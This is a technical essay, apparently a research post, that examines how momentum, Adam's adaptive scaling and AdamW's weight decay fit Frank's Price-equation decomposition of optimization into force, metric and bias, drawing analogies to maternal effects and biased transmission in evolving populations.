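$$Mf = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & d \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} g \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Any $d$ above 1 makes this matrix positive definite. The update doesn't determine $d$ any further, because $d$ only ever multiplies zero.

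Enlarging the state doesn't remove the bias, because the terms in $m$ still have to go there. (Some other general formulas for optimizers put the exchange between position and velocity in a rotational term.) But the bias now depends only on the present state, as the pull of weight decay does. Gradients also don't have to change category as they age. Each one acts once, as a force on both position and velocity, and the velocity carries its effect into later steps.

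### Momentum in evolving populations

The populations in the Price equation examples have no velocity, because offspring inherit a trait value but not a direction of change. If all the birds leave equally many chicks and the chicks resemble their parents, the average beak length stays the same, however fast it was rising before. Past selection affects the variance that remains, but variance only rescales the effect of current selection.

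Kirkpatrick and Lande, in *The evolution of maternal characters* (1989), described a kind of inheritance that does produce carry-over, in which an offspring's trait depends on its genes and also directly on its mother's trait. *How to Account for Past Selection When Maternal Effects Are Cascading* gives the example of rats. Daughters of mothers that lick and groom their young a lot do the same with their own young, so the tendency can pass to granddaughters and beyond without being inherited genetically.

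Suppose beak length is a genetic part plus half the mother's beak length, and selection for long beaks has raised the genetic part to 6 mm. The average will eventually settle at 12 mm, because $6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 12 = 12$. If selection stops when the average is 11 mm, the next generation averages $6 + 5.5 = 11.5$ mm, and the two after that average 11.75 and 11.875 mm. Beaks keep getting longer even though the genes have stopped changing and no bird has an advantage. Each increase is half of the one before, just as each coasting step of the optimizer was 0.9 times the one before. If 11 mm were the ideal length, the population would overshoot it. If the maternal coefficient, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ here, were negative, the response to selection could slow down or even reverse for a time.

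The Price equation assigns this carry-over unambiguously to $\gamma$. Once all birds have the same fitness, every covariance with fitness is zero, so $Mf$ and $C\beta$ vanish and $\gamma$ accounts for the whole 0.5 mm. This favours Frank's treatment of Polyak's method over his treatment of Adam. Earlier selection caused the entire change, so calling $\gamma$ "independent of performance" means only that it excludes any association with fitness differences in the present generation.

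Predicting the next generation requires both the genetic part and the mothers' average, so the biological case corresponds to the enlarged state. The match is good but not perfect, because an optimizer's designer fixes $u$, whereas mothers' influence on their offspring has itself evolved. Earlier models held the maternal coefficient constant, but *When to rely on maternal effects and when on phenotypic plasticity?* lets it evolve along with the trait. *The more you get, the more you give* applies the model to estimates of how mothers influence egg size and juvenile body size, to calculate how fast those traits would evolve.

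### At small learning rates, momentum changes little

*The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) found that momentum often makes very little difference, even though nine tenths of the step counts as bias in the steady example. It compared SGD with and without momentum at the same $\eta$, in the form used here, and proved that over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution of parameters, with a gap of order $\sqrt{\eta/(1-u)}$. Over the much longer span of $1/\eta^2$ steps, once training has reached a connected set of equally good solutions, both methods drift along it in the same way in the limit of small $\eta$.

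This is compatible with the idea that momentum averages out mini-batch noise. Wang and colleagues explain why, using a constant gradient with independent random errors. With $u = 0.9$, momentum makes the variance of a single step 19 times smaller, but after 1,000 steps the variance of the parameter's position is only about 1% smaller. Each error still enters the position in full, spread over later steps, so averaging smooths the path but makes the final position only slightly more certain.

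Their experiments agree at moderate learning rates. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pre-trained language model, on five text classification tasks with 512 examples per class, and averaged the results over five random subsets of the data. Fine-tuning with plain SGD raised the scores by 15 to 46 points. Adding momentum made no difference on two tasks, lowered the score by 0.2 and 0.3 points on two others, and raised it by 0.7 points on the fifth. They also trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, first finding the best learning rate with momentum and then giving plain SGD the equivalent rate. At a batch size of 1,024 the two performed about equally well, but at larger batch sizes, where the best learning rate is higher, momentum was clearly better.

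To find out where that advantage comes from, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller classifier, ResNet-32, on CIFAR-10 images in batches of 512. Momentum did better than plain SGD at the standard setting. The researchers then divided the learning rate by a factor $\ell$, took $\ell$ times as many steps and amplified the gradient noise to compensate. This keeps the overall effects of the gradient and the noise on the same scale while dividing the effect of curvature by $\ell$. The advantage disappeared as $\ell$ grew, so momentum was helping with curvature, as in the canyon, and not with noise. The size of the original advantage is less certain, because the learning rate of 0.2 was the best one for momentum, and plain SGD might have done better at a different rate.

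Plain SGD with $\eta = 0.1$ has a metric of 0.1 and no bias. Momentum with the same $\eta$ has a metric of 0.01 and, on a steady slope, nine times as much bias as force. Two optimizers with such different entries still train almost identically when the learning rate is small enough, so the share of a step that falls under bias is a poor measure of how much the bias affects the outcome. For a fair comparison, an experiment that deletes $\gamma$ must also raise the metric from 0.01 to 0.1. Otherwise it cuts the learning rate to a tenth, and the experimenter might blame the slower training on the loss of momentum.

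The experiments all used SGD. They don't establish how much momentum contributes in AdamW or Muon, or with the very large batches that developers use to train current language models.

### Memory as a change to the loss

Cattaneo and Shigida measure the effect momentum still has when the learning rate is small but not vanishingly small. They replace the old gradients with the current gradient plus a correction.

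The running average gives a weight of $(1-u)u^k$ to the gradient from $k$ steps ago, so the average age of a gradient is $u/(1-u)$, or nine steps when $u = 0.9$. The parameters have meanwhile moved by about $\eta g$ per step. A gradient from $k$ steps ago therefore differs from the current one by about $-k\eta Hg$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $U$. Averaging over all ages gives

$$m_t \approx g - \frac{\eta u}{1-u}\,Hg = \nabla\!\left(U - \frac{\eta u}{2(1-u)}\,\lVert\nabla U\rVert^2\right)$$

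because $Hg$ is half the gradient of $\lVert\nabla U\rVert^2$. To this order, momentum is plain gradient descent on a modified loss with an added penalty for steep places. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $u = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.45 times the squared length of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.001$ it is 0.0045 times that, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that momentum hardly matters at small learning rates. With mini-batches, momentum on average also adds a penalty on the variance of the mini-batch gradients, with a factor of 0.024 at $\eta = 0.1$. (Penalties of this kind may affect which solution training reaches.)

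Cattaneo and Shigida apply the same method to AdamW. The running average of gradients again contributes a penalty with a factor of $u/(1-u) = 9$, this time on the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The memory in Adam's scaling contributes a larger term of the opposite sign. But the momentum part has the same sign and nine-step delay as in Polyak's method, which is another reason to assign momentum to the same place in both.

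The modified loss gives another way to fit momentum into Frank's form. The force is the gradient of the modified performance at the current parameters, the metric is $\eta$, and the bias is zero. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, showed that a single modified loss reproduces momentum exactly if every step uses the full training data, the learning rate is small enough, and the velocity starts at the right value for the starting point. From other starting velocities, the method approaches this behaviour exponentially fast. The modified loss has zero gradient at the same points as the original, so momentum neither creates nor removes solutions in this regime.

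In practice, training starts with zero velocity and uses mini-batches. An exact description then needs a different modified loss at each step, and it exists whenever

$$\eta(1-u)\,h \le (1-\sqrt{u})^2$$

where $h$ is the largest curvature. For $u = 0.9$ the right-hand side is about 0.0026. In the canyon, where $h$ is 100, the guarantee holds only for $\eta$ up to about 0.00026, far below plain gradient descent's own limit of 0.02. The modified loss therefore covers none of the range in which momentum allows larger steps than plain gradient descent.

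A better proof could not remove this limit on the learning rate. Beyond it, a run can land exactly on a peak with velocity left and move off on the next step, while a run that starts there with zero velocity stays. The same position can therefore lead to different next steps, so no force that depends only on position can describe both runs, whatever loss it is derived from. At those learning rates, the old gradients have to stay in the bias term or in an enlarged state.

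## Assigning adaptive step sizes

For Adam, Frank takes the metric $M$ to be a diagonal matrix. Its entry for each parameter depends on $v_t$, the running average of that parameter's squared gradients:

$$M = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}$$

Adam's scaling fits the algebra because it multiplies the gradient just as $M$ multiplies $f$, but its interpretation as a metric is in doubt. Frank describes metrics in general as rescaling movement by inverse curvature, and Adam never computes a second derivative. If squared gradients could substitute for curvature, Adam would be a version of Newton's method that needs less computation.

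### Why inverse curvature makes a good metric

Let $K = -H$ be the curvature matrix, which is positive definite near a peak. To second order, a step $\Delta\theta$ changes performance by

$$\Delta U \approx f^\top\Delta\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top K\,\Delta\theta$$

The first term is the gain if the slope stayed the same along the whole step. The second is the cost of the slope flattening out or reversing. Frank fixes the quadratic cost and looks for the step with the largest first-order gain. At that step $f$ has to be proportional to $K\Delta\theta$, which gives

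$$\Delta\theta \propto K^{-1}f$$

This is Newton's step, $Mf$ with $M = K^{-1}$. In the canyon from earlier, where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, the slopes at the point (0.1, 1) have sizes 10 and 1. Newton's method divides them by the curvatures, 100 and 1, and moves the parameters by 0.1 and 1, straight to the peak. The first-order gain is 2, compared with only 1.43 for a step along the plain gradient with the same quadratic penalty, because nearly all of that step's penalty comes from the steep direction.

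But the algebra works for any positive definite $K$. Every metric is optimal for the penalty defined by its own inverse. Adam's metric, for example, is optimal if the penalty for moving a parameter is $\sqrt{v}$ times the squared distance. So the argument supports a particular metric only if there is a separate reason to care about its penalty. Newton's method has such a reason, because its penalty is the performance that the step loses to curvature.

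Amari's natural gradient has a different one. Many networks output probabilities, and the natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes those probabilities. For small steps the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \mathrm{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)^\top\right]$$

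The average is over labels $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. The best step for a fixed change in the predictions is proportional to $F^{-1}f$, so parameters that strongly influence the output move less. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that $F$ also captures part of the loss's curvature for the usual losses, and all of it when the model fits the data perfectly.

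Frank's Fisher matrix differs because he averages over alternative parameter vectors instead of labels. A single network has no such alternatives, so he has to choose their weights, which he makes proportional to $e^{bU}$, where $b$ is a constant. The Fisher matrix is then proportional to the curvature averaged over a region, with most of the weight where performance is high.

### Comparing Adam's scaling with curvature

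Two differences between Frank's reconstruction and Adam's actual step don't matter here. The extra factor of $1/(1-u)$ is the same for every parameter at every step, so replacing $\eta$ with $\eta/10$ removes it when $u = 0.9$. (In AdamW, $\lambda$ would then have to be ten times larger, because $\eta$ multiplies the weight decay too.)

The bias correction he omits multiplies every parameter's step by $\sqrt{1-s^t}/(1-u^t)$, apart from a small effect of $c$. With the default settings, this factor is 0.32 at the first step and 0.15 at the tenth, and it approaches 1 over a few thousand steps. A learning rate schedule can reproduce it, but a constant learning rate can't.

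We can isolate the scaling by switching off both running averages, so that $v$ is just the current squared gradient, and ignoring $c$. At (0.1, 1) in the canyon, Adam then divides 10 by 10 and 1 by 1, so it moves both parameters by $\eta$, whereas Newton's step moves the second parameter ten times as far as the first. No choice of $\eta$ gives Adam that ratio. With $\eta = 0.1$, Adam reaches the peak in $\theta_1$ but covers only a tenth of the distance in $\theta_2$. Raising $\eta$ to 1 takes it to the peak in $\theta_2$ but moves $\theta_1$ to −0.9, and the loss rises from 1 to 40.5.

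The canyon has the same curvature everywhere, so an inverse-curvature metric should be the same everywhere too. Adam's isn't:

| Point | Sizes of the slopes | Newton's metric | Adam's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 100 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | $0.01\eta$ and $\eta$ |
| (0.1, 1) | 10 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | $0.1\eta$ and $\eta$ |
| (0.01, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | $\eta$ and $\eta$ |
| (0.001, 1) | 0.1 and 1 | 0.01 and 1 | $10\eta$ and $\eta$ |

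On this surface, the slope is curvature times distance from the peak, so Adam divides by both. Its metric matches Newton's when the two parameters are equally far from the peak. In the last row, Adam's step size is ten times larger in the steep direction, when it should be a hundred times larger in the shallow one.

*Obliviate* (2026), a paper on removing data from recommender systems, derives Adam's scaling as a diagonal Newton method by assuming that curvature is proportional to the root of the average squared gradient. That assumption is what needs to be shown, and it holds in only one of the four rows. *AdaMeZO* (2026), which introduces a memory-saving variant of Adam, calls the second moment "a rough approximation to the inverse Hessian". But Adam divides by the root of $v$, so $v$ would have to resemble the Hessian, not its inverse.

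Adam also differs from Newton's method and from a population in that its path depends on the units of its parameters. Measuring beak length in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100 and divides the slope of fitness by 10, so the response to selection, $Mf$, becomes ten times larger numerically but is physically the same. Inverse curvature, the metric in Newton's method, also grows by a factor of 100. Adam's metric grows only by a factor of 10, so $Mf$ stays at $\eta$ whether the unit is a centimetre or a millimetre.

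Frank's summary of the metric as inverse curvature doesn't cover Adam, one of his main examples. "Instead of inverse curvature", he correctly writes, Adam's metric is an inverse combination of the gradient's magnitude and the noise in its mini-batch estimate. It shortens steps where the slope is large, the noise is high, or both. He still holds that Adam's history of gradients captures some aspects of curvature, and it might do so in two ways.

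### The dispute over Fisher information

One way to interpret Adam's step sizes is through the Fisher matrix $F$, which is also an average of squared gradients. Kingma and Ba suggested the connection when they introduced Adam, and *FAdam* (Hwang, 2024) explains what it requires. The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, so that the gradients Adam computes are the ones in $F$. Adam then keeps only the diagonal of $F$ and uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. It also averages the gradients of a mini-batch before squaring them, although $F$ requires squaring first, and smooths the result over many steps. Adam divides by the square root of this estimate, whereas the natural gradient divides by $F$ itself.

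Most of the dispute is about the labels. The matrix is called the empirical Fisher when it uses the training labels instead of the model's own, and Kunstner and colleagues argue that it doesn't generally contain curvature information. The canyon illustrates why, since it is the loss of a linear model with two training examples, whose predictions are $10\,\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and whose targets are both zero. The true Fisher matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal at every point, exactly like the curvature. The empirical Fisher multiplies each of these entries by the square of the corresponding prediction error.

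At (0.1, 1) both errors are 1, so the empirical Fisher happens to be exactly right, and Adam's formula without the square root agrees with Newton's method. At (0.2, 2) the entries are four times too large, and at (0.05, 0.5) they are four times too small. Dividing the gradient by them gives steps of 0.05 and 0.5 from the farther point and 0.2 and 2 from the nearer one, so the steps get longer as the peak gets closer. Kunstner and colleagues found this inverse scaling in their experiments. They also found errors of direction, including a housing-price regression where the empirical Fisher's step pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient.

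Hwang replies that such failures come from continuous outputs. A language model chooses among discrete tokens and often puts most of its probability on a few of them, so he expects the observed token to be a fair sample of what the model would have produced. Two of the three datasets in Kunstner and colleagues' main comparison were for classification, so Hwang is wrong about the outputs when he writes that they used only continuous examples. The empirical Fisher worked well on one of these two datasets and badly on the other, where its direction was right but its step sizes were poor.

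The empirical Fisher can also be a poor approximation of the Fisher information when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The squared slope of the label's log-probability with respect to the model's score for "yes" is 0.0001 if the label is "yes" and 0.98 if it is "no". Weighting these by the model's probabilities gives a Fisher information of 0.0099. If 99% of the training labels in such cases are "yes", the empirical Fisher is also 0.0099. But if the model has memorized its training data, so that the label in these cases is always "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times too small.

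It therefore matters whether the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels it trains on. Kunstner and colleagues say this requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to find it, and they doubt that these conditions are often met in practice. Large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the empirical Fisher towards zero while the curvature generally stays positive. A language model that sees each text only once has less chance to memorize, so Hwang's argument is more plausible there than for an image classifier that sees the same images many times. Even then, it applies only once the predictions have become accurate, not at the start of training.

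The approximation is also avoidable. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with about the same amount of computation.

Using only the diagonal of $F$ is also a problem because the off-diagonal entries can be individually small but have a large sum. Hwang cites a proof that in random networks they are smaller than the diagonal entries by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$ for a matrix with $n$ rows, but each row has $n-1$ of them. With $n = 10{,}000$ and a diagonal entry of 1, off-diagonal entries of 0.01 with the same sign add up to about 100 in each row.

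Hwang explains the square root in Adam by arguing that natural gradients from different points can't be properly averaged, because each point has its own metric. He instead averages an ordinary vector, $g/\sqrt{F}$ with $F$ diagonal, whose length equals that of the natural gradient under the metric at that point. At (0.1, 1) this vector has entries of size 1 and 1, while the natural gradient has entries of size 0.1 and 1. The vector is the natural gradient expressed in rescaled coordinates that make the metric flat. Converting it back to the original parameters requires dividing by $\sqrt{F}$ again, which Adam doesn't do, so Adam's step points in a different direction from the natural gradient.

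Hwang also tested different powers on a language model with a billion parameters, and the square root did best. This result supports using the square root, but it counts against his explanation of Adam's success, because the power that the natural gradient uses did worse. His modified optimizer, FAdam, reduced the average word error rate on a speech recognition benchmark from 1.93% to 1.89%. FAdam also changes the order of momentum and scaling, clips large steps and rescales weight decay, so the improvement can't be credited to a better Fisher estimate.

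More recent work has narrowed the claim. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial on a method that approximates more than the diagonal, describes Adam's running average as motivated by the empirical Fisher but not equivalent to it. *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) defends $v$ as a proxy for curvature, but only near the optimum of a fine-tuned model. It also assumes that the network's own curvature is negligible there and that the network's predictions match the data. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) compares $v$ with a directly computed "Fisher" in six applications. That quantity is the empirical Fisher, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that either measures curvature.

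Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, compared the two methods on three small regressions and a network of 692 parameters. Adam's misalignment with the natural gradient appeared to rise to about 1,000 on the network, although Adam reached the lowest loss. The measure doesn't support this reading:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta}}{|\Delta\theta^\top g|}$$

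Paka-Hegde treats a score of zero as perfect alignment, but the exact natural gradient has a score of $1/\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}$, which grows without limit as the gradient shrinks. In the canyon, this score is 0.71 at (0.1, 1) and 71 at (0.001, 0.01). A large score may therefore mean only that training was nearly finished.

### Curvature through oscillation

The other way curvature can enter Adam's metric doesn't involve probabilities. To see it, we can restore the running average of squared gradients, $v$, leave momentum off, and consider one parameter with curvature $h$. If $M$ is above $2/h$, the limit for plain gradient descent, the parameter overshoots the peak by more each time, so its gradients grow, $v$ grows and $M$ falls. If $M$ is below $2/h$, the parameter closes in on the peak, so its gradients shrink and $M$ rises. This feedback pushes $M$ towards $2/h$.

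In the canyon, the two entries of $M$ settle near 0.02 and 2. Their ratio is exactly the same as in Newton's metric, though Adam doesn't measure curvature. But both entries are twice as large as Newton's, so each parameter bounces between points $\eta/2$ on either side of the peak and gets no closer until the learning rate falls.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) showed that something similar happens in real networks. They trained networks on the full training data at every step. Under plain gradient descent, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches $2/\eta$. The parameters then start to oscillate, which pushes the curvature back down. For RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, they found that oscillation adapts the step sizes to the local curvature and also steers training towards regions of lower curvature,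 where longer steps are stable. The metric and the curvature therefore affect each other. Their equations for the smoothed path accurately predicted the loss curves of several practical architectures.

Adapting by oscillation can work better than measuring the diagonal of the curvature matrix. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) constructs a regression with two blocks of 100 parameters each. Every parameter has a curvature of 1 when it moves alone, but the curvature is 100 when the whole first block moves together. A metric built from the diagonal gives all 200 parameters the same step size, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.02 to keep the first block stable, although the second would be stable at anything up to 2. Adam's step sizes settle near 0.02 for the first block and near 2 for the second. Halving the learning rate at every step after that reduces the error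 quickly.

This self-tuning depends on precise gradients. Liu and colleagues proved that, on linear regression with gradients from single examples, Adam's scaling behaves like one over the square root of the curvature, up to factors that depend on the loss. If the canyon's two inputs are Gaussian with variances of 100 and 1, the entry for the steep direction is always between 0.058 and 0.173 times the entry for the shallow one. One over the square root of the curvature would give 0.1, and Newton's metric 0.01. The full-data metric in the table, by contrast, ranges from 0.01 to 10. The batch size therefore affects what Adam's metric measures, which the discussion of noise covers.

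Frank's idea of a population spread over time has some support. Integration by parts shows that if a network wandered over the performance surface and spent time at each point in proportion to $e^{bU}$, its average squared gradient would be exactly $1/b$ times the average curvature. The history of gradients would then measure curvature after all, and Adam's square root would again turn it into the square root of curvature. But a network making steady progress doesn't wander this way.

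The resemblance to inverse curvature isn't always an advantage either. On a non-convex variant of logistic regression, Liu and colleagues proved that Adam's scaling converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, while inverse-curvature scaling converges more slowly as that number grows. Inverse-curvature scaling needs a small learning rate to stay stable far from the solution, and in their proof the rate can't be increased later. They also cite experiments by Abreu and colleagues (2025), in which a curvature-based method that chose a new step size at every update trained language models in fewer steps than Adam.

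### A metric built from the force

In all of these cases Adam computes $M$ from the gradients that it then multiplies by $M$. Without averaging and with $c$ negligible, this leaves only the sign of the force:

$$Mf = \eta\,\frac{g_t}{|g_t|} = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

Kunstner and colleagues note that the square root keeps steps from lengthening near the peak, as they do with the empirical Fisher, but also moves Adam even further from the natural gradient and closer to this sign rule.

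The running average delays the cancellation. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1 for a long time and jumps to 2. With $s = 0.999$ and no momentum, the step doubles at first. After 700 steps it has shrunk to 1.26 times its original length, and it eventually returns to the original length. With $s = 0.95$, the same decline takes about 14 steps. Over a stretch much shorter than the memory of $v$, the metric is nearly fixed and $Mf$ behaves like a real product, in which a stronger force produces a proportionally longer step. Over longer periods, only the direction of a steady force affects the step.

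A population's metric depends on past selection, but not in the same way that Adam's depends on past gradients. Suppose log fitness rises linearly with a trait and the population is Gaussian. Selection then moves the mean without changing the variance, so doubling the slope doubles the response in every generation. Adam's metric halves when the slope doubles, once the running average has adjusted, so its step stays the same. Newton's method has no finite metric in this case because the curvature is zero.

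The same difference affects the gain in performance, which is $f^\top M f$ to first order. In the population, doubling the slope quadruples the gain, because both the step and the improvement per unit of distance double. Under Adam, the long-run gain only doubles. Frank uses the same notation for both, but an argument that varies $f$ while holding $M$ fixed holds for the population but fails for Adam over any period longer than Adam's memory.

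## Assigning weight decay and other regularizers

Weight decay subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the parameters at every step. For plain gradient descent with decay, Frank takes the gradient as the force and puts the decay in the bias:

$$M = \eta I, \qquad f = g_t, \qquad C\beta = 0, \qquad \gamma = -\eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

He describes $\gamma$ as a pull toward a prior value, in this case zero, and adds that parameters that only weakly improve performance end up close to it. Suppose performance is $-\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-5)^2$, with its peak at 5 and a curvature of $h$. The gradient and the decay cancel at

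$$\theta = \frac{5h}{h+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a parameter with a curvature of 1 settles at 4.55, and one with a curvature of 0.01 settles at 0.45.

The alternative is to subtract an L2 penalty from performance itself, which gives $U - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The gradient becomes $g_t - \lambda\theta_t$, all of which is force, so there is no bias. Plain SGD takes the same step either way, so you can't tell from a record of the training run which description is right.

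Frank's wording doesn't settle the assignment either. He defines force to include processes that constrain an increase in performance, as a penalty does, and he calls decay a "static force" but lists it under bias. The word "prior" also fits the penalty better. In Bayesian statistics, a Gaussian prior centred on zero adds $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the log-probability that training maximizes, so this term is part of performance.

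### Under Adam, the placement changes the step

The metric multiplies the force but not the bias, which matters under Adam because its metric differs from one parameter to another. Take two weights, both equal to 1, with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Their gradients have different typical sizes, so that $\sqrt{v}$ is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. Holding $v$ fixed and ignoring $c$, one step shrinks them by these amounts:

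| | $\sqrt{v} = 10$ | $\sqrt{v} = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the force, $\eta\lambda\theta/\sqrt{v}$ | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Decay in the bias, $\eta\lambda\theta$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The first row shows Adam with an L2 penalty, and the second shows AdamW. The L2 penalty shrinks one weight a hundred times as fast as the other, although the weights are equal. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty coefficient makes the two methods agree unless the metric is a multiple of the identity matrix.

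Holding $v$ fixed ignores the penalty's own contribution to $v$. For the second weight, the penalty's gradient is 0.1, as large as the gradients from the data. If the data gradients are +0.1 or −0.1 at random, $\sqrt{v}$ rises to 0.14 and the weight shrinks by 0.0007 instead of 0.001. If a weight gets no gradient from the data, the penalty supplies both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step, so the weight moves toward zero by about $\eta$ per step regardless of $\lambda$.

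Adam with a penalty regularizes the first weight a hundred times more slowly, but the balance point is still $g = \lambda\theta$, as under SGD, because the metric slows the data's gradient for that weight by the same factor. With decay in the bias, the metric rescales only the data's gradient, and the balance point moves to $g = \lambda\sqrt{v}\,\theta$. The balance point therefore depends on the metric when decay is placed in the bias, but not when it is placed in the force.

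Loshchilov and Hutter showed that if the metric never changes, AdamW can still be described with a penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \sqrt{v_i}\,\theta_i^2$, which is heavier for weights with large gradients. In practice $v$ changes at every step, so the penalty does too, and AdamW doesn't climb any fixed penalized performance.

The original evidence for AdamW came from image classification. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, with many combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ and three learning rate schedules. Decoupled decay gave lower test error than an L2 penalty under all three schedules. Adam's best results with an L2 penalty were no better than its results without one. In longer runs at the default learning rate, AdamW's test error was a relative 15% lower than Adam's on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with small images.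 Loshchilov and Hutter cautioned that these results still had to be confirmed on other tasks.

They also claimed that decoupling lets people tune $\lambda$ and $\eta$ almost independently, but that depends on the implementation. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, point out that the major software libraries multiply $\lambda$ by the learning rate, unlike the original formula. With the libraries' $-\eta\lambda\theta$, halving $\eta$ also halves the decay.

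Why AdamW works better is less certain. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) offers an explanation based on how far each step turns a layer's weight vector. This matters because many layers feed into a normalization step, which cancels any change in the vector's length. Random steps of length $\eta a$, at right angles to the vector, add $\eta^2a^2$ to its squared length. Decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. When these are equal, each step turns the vector by

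$$\frac{\eta a}{\lVert\theta\rVert} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$$

radians, or 0.014 with the numbers above, in every layer. With an L2 penalty and fixed $v$, $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/\sqrt{v}$. A layer with $\sqrt{v} = 10$ then turns by 0.0045 per step and one with $\sqrt{v} = 0.1$ by 0.045, so some layers learn much faster than others. *Rotational Equilibrium* presents this imbalance only as a possible reason for AdamW's advantage.

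The same balance causes a problem in AdamW. The vector settles at a length proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so its length drifts downward when a schedule lowers $\eta$. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* removes this drift by making $\lambda$ proportional to $\eta$, and reports steadier weights and gradients than with AdamW.

### Selection against extremes and biased transmission

Biology has a counterpart for each placement. Stabilizing selection favours individuals near some best trait value over those at the extremes, so it is a force. Biased transmission makes offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction, as in the earlier population whose offspring were 10% smaller.

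In this example, the same population has traits 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, and the best value is zero. If the three fitnesses are 1.3, 1 and 0.7 and offspring match their parents, selection lowers the average to 1.8. If everyone leaves equally many offspring and each offspring's trait is 10% smaller than its parent's, the average also falls to 1.8.

Selection and biased transmission can produce the same record of averages, but we can distinguish them using family records. Under selection, parents with a trait of 3 leave fewer than half as many offspring as parents with a trait of 1, and offspring have the same trait value as their parents. Under biased transmission, all parents leave the same number of offspring, but the offspring have smaller trait values than their parents. An experimenter can also let every parent contribute the same number of offspring, picked at random. This removes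 selection among parents, so any remaining change comes from transmission.

If large chicks tend to die young, a researcher who measures only the survivors can mistake selection within families for biased transmission, so the measurements have to start at hatching. A year of poor food can also make all chicks smaller. This appears as bias in the Price equation but isn't a property of inheritance, and it should disappear in chicks raised on a standard diet.

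Another test, which corresponds to Adam, uses the variance of the population. As before, putting the traits 0.1 apart instead of 1 makes selection a hundred times weaker, so it lowers the average by only 0.002, while transmission still lowers it by 0.2. The L2 penalty likewise shrank one weight a hundred times more slowly than the other, whereas AdamW's decay behaves like transmission.

Loshchilov and Hutter cite a statistical argument by Aitchison that supports the same placement of weight decay. It treats training as tracking a moving target, since the best value of one parameter changes whenever the others do. Between mini-batches, the estimate of every parameter shrinks by the same small fraction. Each mini-batch then shifts the estimate by the gradient times the remaining uncertainty, which is the metric. Weight decay is the shrinkage in the first stage, so the metric does not multiply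 it. But the argument depends on the assumption that shrinkage is uniform, which Aitchison includes to stop the values from growing without limit.

### AdamW's limit on the largest weight

Without its running averages, Adam moves each parameter by $\eta$ per step, however small the gradient. Decay moves it back by $\eta\lambda|\theta|$. The two are equal at $|\theta| = 1/\lambda$, and beyond that decay wins even if every gradient points outward:

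$$|\theta_{t+1}| \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,|\theta_t| + \eta$$

If $|\theta_t|$ is at most $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is too. If $|\theta_t|$ is larger, its excess over $1/\lambda$ shrinks by at least a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, no weight can settle at a magnitude above 10.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a stronger result for the full optimizer. Suppose every step uses all the training data, the learning rate never rises and its sum over all steps is infinite, and $u \le s$. If AdamW converges, the final point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with every weight at most $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. Each weight there either has a zero gradient or sits at the limit with its gradient pushing outward.

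This means that decay has no effect on where a weight settles until the weight reaches the limit. For the parameter with its peak at 5, the difference from a penalty is large:

| Curvature | $\lambda$ | SGD with decay, or Adam with an L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 |

Frank's remark that weakly useful parameters end up near the prior value fits the third column but not the fourth. Under AdamW, the curvature doesn't matter, because Adam scales up a weak gradient until it is large enough to counter the decay.

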